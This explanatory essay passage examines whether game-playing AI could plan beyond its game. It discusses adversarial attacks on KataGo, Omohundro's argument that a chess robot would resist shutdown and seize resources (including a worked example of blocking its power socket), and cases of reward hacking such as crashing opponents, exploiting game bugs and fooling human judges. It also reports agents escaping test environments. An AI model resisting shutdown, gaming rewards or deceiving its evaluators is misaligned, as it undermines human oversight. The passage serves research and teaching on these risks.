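Taking pieces away from an engine before the game starts is another disturbance, and it helps to show how wide the basin is. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, despite starting two pawns down, according to the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. Such a win counts for more bits than one from the normal starting position. If a player of Nakamura's strength would beat him in one game out of four on level terms, and in one out of 64 when two pawns down, the same victory is worth 2 bits on level terms and 6 bits at odds. (These probabilities are again invented.)

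It is a little odd that minimax search is good at winning from a handicap. The search assumes the opponent will make the best replies, and if the handicap is large enough, every line loses against those. The engine can then win only if the human makes a mistake, which the search assumes won't happen. It may get one simply by choosing the most stubborn defence. Some handicaps are too great for any player to overcome, since a lone king can never give checkmate.

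An engine can also have plenty of extra material and misjudge its value. In the post's main example, White has extra pieces but no way to break through. White can shuffle rooks around indefinitely, but Black can ignore them and keep moving his king, so the position is a draw. Chess players call such a defence a fortress. According to the post, people who have just learned the game can see that the position is drawn.

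Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White because its evaluation counts pieces in White's favor even though they can't do anything. The score becomes correct only once the search can reach a draw under the fifty-move rule. That draw can be as far as 100 plies away, since the rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the author, Leela Chess Zero does no better on these positions.

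An engine playing White can miss a win by heading for the fortress, which it wrongly evaluates as winning, instead of playing a line that really wins. Once the position is drawn, shuffling rooks does White no harm. The author recalls a puzzle in which the engine recommended a line it evaluated as winning, then changed its assessment to a draw as he and a friend stepped through the moves. He has since lost the position, so nobody can check the story.

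Stockfish's developers could probably fix some of this. According to a commenter on the post, every change to the program has to pass Fishtest, which plays the engine against itself to catch any loss of strength. Fortresses are rare, and recognising them has historically not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it wouldn't be very hard to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

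### Opponents that look for weak spots

Researchers have found much worse failures in Go by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their method resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack therefore requires running positions through the network, but not reading its parameters.

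In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack won 97.3% of games against a 2022 KataGo network using 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's tree search, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. Wang and colleagues also show a game that the adversary won when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

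The adversary loses to amateurs at Go. Suppose a player of its general standard would beat KataGo once in a million games. The adversary's win then represents about 20 bits of steering against KataGo, and perhaps none against a local club player. In this game the opponent is part of the domain, so a system can steer very well against one opponent and badly against all others.

Humans can also carry out cyclic attacks, and they can easily teach a novice to defend against them, so it is surprising that attempts to defend game engines have achieved so little. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

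KataGo's developer had already tried training on examples of the attack. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-written positions based on it. This worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without using search. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later networks.

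Over nine rounds, they also alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. They built a Go program on a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar engines use, which process the board through small local patches. The win rates below are theirs, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

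| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
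| The same network | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same network | The same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack adapted to it | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helps, and in one case almost eliminates the problem, but not reliably. The attacks also took much less computing power than training their targets. The gift attack used 6% as much, and the separate attack on the arms-race network used less than 5%. These results cover networks up to May 2024 and don't give win rates for newer versions of KataGo.

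The gift attack shows that KataGo's failures aren't limited to positions with rings of stones. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. It makes this serious mistake even though it handles the rules of Go well and one of its network's inputs marks the moves made illegal by the ban on repetition.

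KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks use a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method breaks down on large groups. The transformer's defeats are evidence against that explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. They think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only meets opponents that match its strength and judge positions the same way is unlikely to explore strategies that neither side would choose. Stockfish's developers also rely on self-play when they test a change in Fishtest, so a fortress that rarely arises between two copies of Stockfish has little effect on the score.

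## Would a more powerful chess engine begin to plan about the world outside the board?

With more computing power, a chess engine looks further ahead and judges positions better. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that its plans would eventually take in the computer it runs on and the people nearby. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. Otherwise, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

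### The chess robot

Nobody has to program this behaviour into the robot. Omohundro's claim is that it would arise as a set of instrumental subgoals, things the robot pursues because they help it reach a further objective. He went through the reasoning in a talk in March 2008 and again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Put together, it has five premises:

1. The robot's objective is to win as many chess games as possible against good players, including games it hasn't started yet.
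2. It always takes the action that it expects to serve this objective best.
3. A robot without power wins no games. More computing power would improve its play, copies of it could play more games, and a change of objective would leave it playing less chess.
4. The robot's model of the world includes these facts, and some of its actions can affect them.
5. Nothing in its objective counts against harming people.

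If all five are true, the robot will try to stop people from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it will look for a way to stop him permanently, since a score that counts only chess wins doesn't penalize murder. It will also try to get money for chess books and tutors, and Omohundro thinks it would rob banks to do so.

Stockfish and AlphaZero fail the first premise, because each plays only for the result of the current game, and the fourth, because their models contain nothing outside the game. In the talk, Omohundro did include a condition like the fourth premise when he limited his reasoning to systems with some ability to model the future effects of their actions. Stockfish has that ability in a limited sense, because it models how its moves change the board, but the robot needs to model how its actions affect plugs, bank accounts and roboticists.

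*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro's shorter version of the argument, makes this gap easy to miss. It says that if your goal is to play good chess, and "being turned off means that you ...", then you should try to stay on. Being turned off does mean that Stockfish plays no chess, but Stockfish could act on this fact only if its forward model included it.

Omohundro adds that the same logic applies to insect hives and bacteria, which suggests that a system could come to protect itself without a model of the outside world. Bacteria can avoid danger without representing it, because evolution has removed those that didn't avoid it. Training could similarly lead a chess program to avoid interruptions if interrupted games counted as losses, as with the faulty board that tripped a fuse. AlphaZero's training contained no such pressure, because its score depended only on the results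 of simulated games.

There is a mathematical version of the argument, and it relies on the same premise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions, each with its own states, actions and transition rule. The agent has a pool of resources, which determine what actions it can take. Its utility, the number it tries to maximise, is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions:

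*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*<sub>n</sub>(*s*<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose region 1 is a chessboard, region 2 is a room full of processors, and the agent is indifferent to the room, so *U*<sub>2</sub> has the same value whatever happens there. Suppose also that the agent can take the processors without permanently using up anything it needs for the board. Then taking them can't lower the best score it can achieve, because it can always leave them idle. If the extra processors make a better chess plan possible, taking them raises that score, so the agent has a reason to take them even though it is indifferent to the room.

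The theorem is useful because it challenges the assumption, which people sometimes make, that a machine with no interest in them would leave them alone. But the agent it describes chooses the best feasible plan across all regions, so the room is in its domain from the start, whereas a chess engine's only region is the board. The theorem describes what happens once a planner's model and actions extend to the room, but it doesn't show that better play would extend them.

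### Which machines the argument is about

Jan Broersen argued in 2018 that it "makes no sense" to suggest that a chess program would step outside its search space if it had enough computing power. People define that space to be the game of chess, he wrote, and the program's goal has meaning only relative to it. His post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, appeared on the website of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems.

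Broersen anticipates the response that someone could give the program a larger search space, with strategies that aren't part of chess. He says this begs the question, since nobody should be surprised when the program finds strategies in that space. If you teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he says, you shouldn't complain when it kills its opponent.

In the drone example, Broersen agrees with Omohundro that a planner with harmful strategies in its search space may choose them, but they disagree about whether Omohundro's robot is that kind of planner. Omohundro's wording leaves this unclear. He attributes the drives to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and in the talk he included all the systems that speakers at the conference had discussed. Stockfish is a counterexample if "advanced" means very good at a task, but it falls outside his claim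 if the word means able to model and act on the world in general.

The second reading is more charitable, and even a hostile critic adopted it. When Loosemore (2014) quoted Omohundro's sentence about the chess robot in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he replaced its subject with "[the AGI]" (artificial general intelligence). His objection was that the drives depend on how such a system is built. He thought Omohundro had assumed a logic-based machine that maximises an explicit utility function, and that a system that balanced many weak constraints at once, as he believes human brains do, wouldn't behave like that.

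Stockfish bears on Loosemore's objection because it is about as close as any working program comes to the single-minded maximiser that worries him. It shows none of the drives, so explicit maximisation isn't enough to produce them. What the maximiser can represent and do also matters.

Broersen says that people define the search space of every existing AI system. He is right about chess programs, but his point is less reassuring about general learners. In a sense, people also define the search space of a language model that can write and run code, but that space includes any program the model can write, so the fact that people defined it doesn't rule out much.

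### Unlimited computing power

A chess engine with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it wouldn't need an evaluation function. (This assumes that it treats the fifty-move rule as ending the game, so that every line does end.) Minimax would then work back from real results instead of estimates, which would make the value of every position exact.

A chess engine's search starts from a chess position, and every legal move leads to another chess position, so every node in the tree is a chess position, however large the tree gets. No node describes the computer's power supply, so no value in the tree depends on it. The search ends with a best chess move, or several equally good ones.

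More computing power only adds more chess positions to an engine's search, and it stops helping once the engine has calculated their exact values. An engine with exact values might even do worse against people than today's Stockfish. If chess is a draw with perfect play, which nobody has proved, many opening moves have the exact value 0. That value doesn't distinguish draws that are difficult for the opponent from easy ones, so the engine might play the first of these moves on its list and allow a grandmaster an easy draw. Setting traps for a fallible opponent requires a model of that opponent's mistakes, which perfect minimax doesn't include.

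The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, whose search uses an exact simulator of the rules. MuZero is a less clear case because no programmer decided what its hidden states represent. But during a match, its parameters are fixed and its only input is the game. A longer search therefore applies the same learned functions more times without adding information about the room. More training on chess games wouldn't add any either, unless something in the room affected the observations or results.

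Engines do make choices about their own computing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a form of meta-reasoning, in which they choose what to think about according to how useful it is to think about it. In AlphaZero, the selection rule does this by deciding where the next simulation goes. The rule chooses only among branches of the tree. Unlike Omohundro's robot, which looks for more computing power, it has no option of obtaining another processor, and no number in its calculation represents how useful one would be.

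### What would have to change

The engine's developers could widen its domain. Suppose a chess robot is playing one game, an operator may cut the power before it ends, and an interrupted game does not count as a win. The robot has three options, with invented probabilities.

| Option | Chance that the power stays on | Chance of winning if it does | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the strongest chess move | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
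| Play a riskier line that ends the game sooner | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.828 |
| Block the socket and play on with less time | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 |

A chess-playing planner would block its power socket if its model included being unplugged, its actions included blocking the socket, and its objective counted the games it would miss while switched off. Omohundro's conclusion that such a system would resist being switched off requires only that it compare the expected scores of its plans. It doesn't need a survival instinct or any resentment of its operator.

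If the robot can no longer block the socket and can only choose chess moves, it picks the line that ends the game sooner, giving up some chess strength to reduce the risk of a power cut. So an engine could plan about the outside world using only legal moves, provided that its model connected those moves to events outside the game.

If the developers instead leave the power supply out of the model, the program predicts that blocking the socket would only waste time and cut its chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.90. It therefore plays the strongest chess move, so adding a robot arm isn't enough to make it behave like Omohundro's robot.

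The robot's behavior also depends on its objective. If the operator replays every interrupted game and only completed games count, a power cut does not lower the robot's score. The strongest chess move is again the best option, even though the robot's model includes the power supply and it could block the socket. Omohundro's robot is scored on wins over its whole future, whereas AlphaZero's search evaluates moves only by the result of the current game. Even if AlphaZero could represent the plug, that objective would not reward staying on after the game ends.

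The way the objective is written can also matter. In his talk, Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot would probably store the number of games it had won in a register, a small piece of computer memory. If its objective were to make that number as large as possible, the best plan might be to increase the number without playing chess. Stockfish can't do this, because none of its moves edits memory.

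The remaining thing to change is the training, which can have two effects. It can give a program a habit that protects the power supply without any plan to do so, as it might on the faulty board. Or, if the training data include rooms, plugs and operators, it can give the program a model that includes them, which the program can then use to plan about them. Making the search faster does not by itself produce either effect.

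### Subgoals on the board

Engines do have instrumental subgoals inside chess, and some of them resemble Omohundro's drives.

| Omohundro's subgoal | Closest thing in chess | What the original requires in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stay switched on | Keep the king safe from checkmate | Whether the program is running |
| Acquire resources | Win pieces, promote a pawn, gain mobility | Processors, money and ways to get them |
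| Make copies of itself | Nothing close | The program as a file that machines can run |
| Improve its algorithms | Nothing close | Its own code |
| Protect its objective | Nothing close | Its own objective, and people who might change it |

Material, the total value of a player's pieces, is the clearest example of a means to an end. An extra rook doesn't count toward the final result, but it usually makes a win more likely. The developers of the 2016 Stockfish wrote the value of material into its evaluation function, whereas AlphaZero was given only the results of games, so any value its network gives to a rook comes from games in which having a rook helped. Engines also give up material when a sacrifice leads to mate, as one would expect from a planner pursuing a win.

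Mobility, the number of moves available to a player, works similarly. A player with more moves has more plans to choose from, and taking moves away from the opponent brings checkmate closer. But if the opponent has no legal move and isn't in check, the game is a draw by stalemate.

Chess also has exceptions to the idea that more resources can't hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on the agent being able to leave a resource unused, but a chess player can't pass. A king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, partly because the lone king often ends up in stalemate. If the defender also has a pawn, the attacker can sometimes force mate, because the defender has to move the pawn when the king has no legal move. In those positions the defender would be better off without the pawn.

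A chess engine uses subgoals like material because its search is limited. The exact calculation above doesn't need a piece count, since it works back from final results alone. A real engine has to stop early and estimate, and it can value a subgoal that no longer helps it win, as Stockfish does when it counts its extra rooks in a blocked position that it can't win. With more computing power, an engine depends less on such estimates, and its choices better serve the objective it already has, which is still the result of a chess game.

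### Agents inside and outside their environment

Stockfish runs on a physical machine, but it plans as if it were outside the world and could affect it only by moving pieces. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this position with Alexei, a character who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

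Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller to mark where she ends and the environment begins. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can modify herself and other things can damage her.

Physically, every chess engine is like Emmy, part of a world in which a person can unplug it, copy it or edit its code. But it models the game as Alexei does, as something separate from itself, and Demski and Garrabrant call agents of that kind "dualistic". The engine predicts its own later moves, since minimax assumes that it will choose the best move whenever its turn comes. But it doesn't represent the computer that will choose those moves, or the chance that the computer will be off by then.

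Dualism doesn't by itself make a planner narrow, however. Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It first gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict what it has observed, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over those that remain. No real computer could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power.

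Suppose AIXI could only send chess moves and receive board positions and results. The rules of chess alone make a fairly short program, so AIXI would give that program a lot of weight at the start. Some longer programs would describe a chess game in a room with an operator who sometimes pulls a plug. If games kept breaking off, which the rules alone don't predict, AIXI would shift weight to programs that included some cause. If those programs implied that certain moves made an interruption less likely, AIXI could choose its moves accordingly.

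Whether unlimited computing power could take a chess player beyond the board depends on which possible environments the program starts with. Exact minimax starts with only chess and uses all its computing power to work out what follows, whereas AIXI starts with every computable environment and uses its power to find out which one it is in. Making Stockfish faster doesn't give it any environments to consider besides chess.

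Even AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if another AIXI agent is present, the true environment is therefore not among those AIXI considers. Theoretical guarantees that assume the true environment is among them then no longer apply.

A planner that is fully included in its own model faces another problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten, and cares only about money. If the agent can predict its own behaviour well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten. To calculate its expected payoff from taking the ten, it has to divide by that probability, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

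Another version of the agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it always takes the five, because it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, since in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A chess engine avoids this problem because it computes the consequence of every legal move without first determining which one its own code will select.

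A machine can plan about its off switch without a complete theory of how an agent like Emmy should reason, which nobody has. The robot with the blocked socket had a simple model with one variable for the power supply and no account of the robot's own thinking, and that was enough to change its choice.

### Does a chess engine have a goal at all?

Some of the disagreement about chess engines is over what "goal" means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour in *The Problem* (2025). It defines such behaviour as persistently modifying the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. An opponent can't get Stockfish to go easy on him, and if he blocks one plan, Stockfish finds another. MIRI adds that goal-oriented behaviour isn't sufficient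 for superintelligence, since otherwise Stockfish would qualify.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post written in response, denies that a chess program is "trying to win". After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't seek out more games to win, bait weaker opponents into mistakes, or claim a win when the opponent makes an illegal move. The author accepts that the program optimises winning, or something close to it, among valid chess moves, but denies that this description still applies once the real world is included.

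His main argument is that many objectives that give the same rewards in legal chess differ outside it. One objective might give +1 for any recorded win, including one obtained by bribery. Another might give +1 only for a win by legal moves. A third might reward winning except when the operator is late for lunch. Ordinary training games wouldn't distinguish between them, so training wouldn't favor the one we would call trying to win in the real world.

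This is more convincing for a trained network than for a program with an explicit score. If AlphaZero could ever represent a bribed win, its scoring rule would determine how to count it. A network's learned forecast contains no such rule, and its output could be almost anything outside the positions it trained on.

The author also believed that many people, including Yudkowsky, thought even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A commenter who works at MIRI and helped to write *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone express that belief. The chess example was meant to answer two common objections, that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. Chess engines do both, so they are "existence proofs". The commenter thinks chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not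 because they lack goals.

The author doubted that reasonable people make those objections, and the commenter answered that members of the general public make them very often. The chess example works as a reply to people who say "never". But the commenter also suggested that if AI can outperform humans at a game with *n* variables, it could plausibly do so at one with 100*n*, or even 10<sup>80</sup>. That claim needs other evidence, because Stockfish's programmers gave it the exact rules of its game, while a planner in the real world would have to find out how things work before it could search.

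In a later comment, the author shifts his emphasis from the number of outputs to the narrowness of training. He predicts that a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without developing a desire to win. He offers no experiment, but the prediction could be tested. Another commenter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AlphaGo had 8.2 million parameters, and suggests that a complex picture of the world might not fit into so few. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Leela network used in the look-ahead experiments has 109 million parameters and learned only from chess.

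The two sides make nearly the same predictions about Stockfish's observable behaviour. Both expect it to keep looking for checkmate after a setback, and neither expects it to guard its power cable. Under MIRI's definition, continuing to look for checkmate is goal-oriented behaviour, at least on the board. The author reserves the term for a system whose choices have a simple description across the whole domain it operates in. Stockfish in the real world doesn't qualify, because it ignores so many things that would help it win.

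MIRI and the author do disagree about general systems. MIRI argues that to complete long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world, a system must tend to keep pursuing its objective around obstacles, and that people who get in the way would count as obstacles. The author replies that such arguments assume robust goals without showing why a useful system must have them. Stockfish can't settle the disagreement, because nothing outside the game appears in its plans as an obstacle.

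## Can a game-playing program affect the world outside its game without planning to?

The chess program that learns to avoid tripping a fuse is imaginary, but researchers have found similar real cases. In one, a program won games by crashing its opponents' software. In another, a circuit used radio waves from nearby computers.

### Searching a model and training on the real thing

The forum essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* explains the difference using the task of finding the heaviest rock that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. One method is to weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet, which is a map of the rocks. Another is to search the territory itself by putting the rocks on a balance one by one, comparing each with the reference weight and with the best rock so far. Both methods use the same algorithm.

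The spreadsheet takes more work to set up, but the same masses can be used to answer many later questions. It is no use for questions about properties nobody entered. As a commenter pointed out, a list of masses doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

Minimax searches a model, which in Stockfish's case contains only the rules of chess. An evolutionary algorithm can instead test programs on real software or hardware. It makes many copies of a program with small random changes, runs each copy, and builds the next generation from those that score highest. It doesn't record why a copy scored well. If a copy happens to trigger a flaw the designers never thought of, and this raises its score, later generations will tend to trigger it too. Reinforcement learning by trial and error can come to exploit flaws in the same way.

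Some commenters doubted that the distinction is sharp, and one noted that most optimisation alternates between the two. AlphaZero does both, since it searches a model to choose its moves and learns from the recorded results of games. If its simulator had a bug that let pawns move backwards, AlphaZero would plan with backward pawn moves, because its search uses that simulator.

Suppose very long games crashed AlphaZero's simulator, and the training software recorded each crash as a win for White. No node in the search tree would represent a crash. But the network receives the move count, so it could learn to forecast better results for White as a game went on, and the search would then steer White toward long games. AlphaZero would be planning, but the crashes would affect its plans only through the network's learned forecasts.

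### The five-in-a-row player

In 1997 a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in five-in-a-row, a version of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tell the story. Most students entered programs that searched for their moves, but one entered a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The network took the board as input and gave the coordinates of its move as output. Its design used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, so a modest change inside the network could move a stone a very long way. (Raising *x* from 5 to 10 takes *e*<sup>*x*</sup> from about 148 to about 22,000.)

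The evolved player won many games by immediately placing a stone extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. If a program stores every square in a rectangle, a stone 10,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically requires it to store 100 million squares. At one byte each, that is about 100 megabytes, more memory than a typical desktop computer had in 1997.

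A good search over the rules of five-in-a-row would have ranked the distant stone near the bottom, because a stone that far away does nothing to build or block a row. The move won only because of how the opponents stored the board, which isn't part of the rules.

If the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, the distant stone would have used almost none of their memory. The evolved network received only the board as input, so it couldn't have detected that its opponents had changed and would presumably have kept wasting its first turn. Further evolution against the new opponents would have eliminated that move. The evolutionary process, but not the finished player, therefore passes the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

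This case is an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues selected it from 90 submissions by researchers, and Risto Miikkulainen, who taught the class, is a co-author. But they published it two decades after the tournament and don't say how many games the player won or how its opponents' code worked.

### The flaw in Q\*bert

The Q\*bert case comes from an experiment in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which used a simple evolutionary method to train networks on eight Atari games, including Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. Each network had about 1.7 million parameters and turned the last few screen images directly into a joystick action, without a tree search. In every round, the researchers tried 798 randomly altered copies of the network and averaged the best 50, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

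Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two exploits in Q\*bert. In one, the agent stops trying to finish the level and jumps off the platforms when an enemy is next to it, so that the enemy follows and dies. They say the agent loses a life but gains enough points to earn another, and can then repeat the trick. Lehman and colleagues say instead that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the agent may only have found an odd strategy that the rules allow.

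The other exploit used a previously unknown bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps around seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000.

The exploit worked in only 8 of 30 test games. All 30 used the same network parameters and differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move, up to 30 steps. This suggests that training had selected a sequence of responses that triggered the bug from some starting conditions. A program that represented the bug and planned to reach it might have adjusted its route when the start changed.

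The evidence isn't conclusive. Nobody knew what triggered the bug, so it may have depended on something that doesn't appear on the screen, in which case a planner could have missed it too. The Sokoban experiments also showed that networks can learn to look ahead without a tree search. Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched the agent's play but didn't examine its activations, so they can't rule that out here. Still, if somebody had moved the bug to the second level, there's no reason to expect that the finished network would have found it there, though it might have with more training.

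A program like MuZero could use planning to exploit a bug. If the bug appeared in its training games, its learned model could come to predict that certain jumps earn huge numbers of points, and its search could then choose those jumps. Because the bug would be in the game's own software, the program would go beyond what the game's designers intended without affecting anything outside that software.

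### The circuit that became a radio

The evolved circuit did interact with the room around it. It wasn't a game player, but the procedure that produced it worked in the same way. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. The goal was a frequency of 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles per second) without the capacitors that normally supply the timing. The algorithm had ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and it tested each design as a physical circuit.

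For signals above 60 hertz, the score was

*a* + *k* · (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) · (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency rewards a steady signal. The researchers counted strength separately, even for noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and evolution needed something to build on. They took 20 samples over two thousandths of a second, so a signal had to look steady only for that long.

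Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had intended them to.

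They published the experiment in the proceedings of a 2002 conference, but their evidence for the source of the signals is indirect. The output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a person's hand came close, which confirmed that the circuits were sensitive enough to work as receivers. The paper doesn't report switching off the computers, which would be the most direct test.

If somebody had moved those computers to another building, the finished circuit would have had nothing to amplify and no way to look for another source. Several of the working oscillators did fail in a similar way, stopping when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the researchers reloaded the same design onto the board, one of these circuits worked again whether the iron was on or off. It had depended on some start-up condition that it couldn't restore itself.

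Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of the environment can affect the circuit, and nobody would have included stray signals from a computer. The five-in-a-row tournament shows a limit to this argument. It took place entirely in software, yet the winning move still depended on the computers' memory. A simulation limits what its program represents, but the program still runs on a real machine that can crash.

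### More recent cases

Researchers still find exploits like these. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs among the ordinary faults to check for, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them new and first-hand. The narrow game players in that collection date from 2024 or earlier. More recent reports mostly concern language-model agents. According to *CheatBench* (2026), some of these agents have broken out of their test environments and attacked outside systems.

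In one of the older cases, teams of agents were trained to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their rewards rose, but the behavior that training had selected was running out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers removed the exploit by changing what happened at the boundary.

The NetHack case, from 2024, shows how better training can uncover exploits that earlier methods missed. The agent's task was to descend through a dungeon and find a character called the Oracle. It reached a record 40% success rate, mostly by staying on the first level and eating a monster that made it hallucinate, so that other monsters kept changing their appearance. When one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the scoring software counted the task as complete. The researchers thought that their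 method, which used a language model to judge progress, reached rarer parts of the game because it explored more deeply.

Extra training on real software gives a program more chances to trigger a flaw, so its effects can extend beyond the intended game even if nobody adds anything to its forward model. Extra search can't do the same for Stockfish, because it only searches chess positions. These collections don't show how often programs trigger such flaws, because the cases were chosen for being the most surprising.

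Training inside a learned model can have the opposite result. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent in a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Those movements exploited errors in the imitation, so they were useless in the real game.

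### Effects that pass through people

Game programs have also changed how people play. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, says that players now accept the idea and that professionals study the corner sequences of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of only $100 or $200. Oversized bets like these have become much more common in high-stakes poker since Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017.

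These changes happened because people studied the games and chose to copy what they saw. AlphaGo's training and its moves in that match would have been the same if every professional had ignored its shoulder hit. The five-in-a-row player's distant stone is different, since evolution kept that move only because it crashed the opponents. Libratus's bets also put pressure on the people at the table, but that pressure is part of poker and counts toward the score.

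A program can learn to influence people without planning to if their reactions determine its score during training. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using feedback from people who compared video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Training reinforced this behaviour because it fooled the judges, and the robot didn't need to represent a person to learn it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A chess program trained to maximise how long its users kept playing could learn similar behaviour, such as losing narrowly to people who were about to give up.

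## Does skill learned in one game carry over to other games or tasks?

DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go. The three networks share only a method, so AlphaZero's ability to play all three games doesn't show that it has a general skill at board games.

Algorithm reuse means applying the same method to a new domain, with fresh training or new rules, while weight reuse means applying the trained parameters themselves. Only weight reuse can lead to transfer, which is better performance in one domain because of training in another.

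DeepMind couldn't have tested the chess network on Go without rebuilding part of it, because its inputs and outputs are designed for moving pieces on an 8×8 board. In Go, players place new stones, and a full-size board is 19×19.

### One method, many separate players

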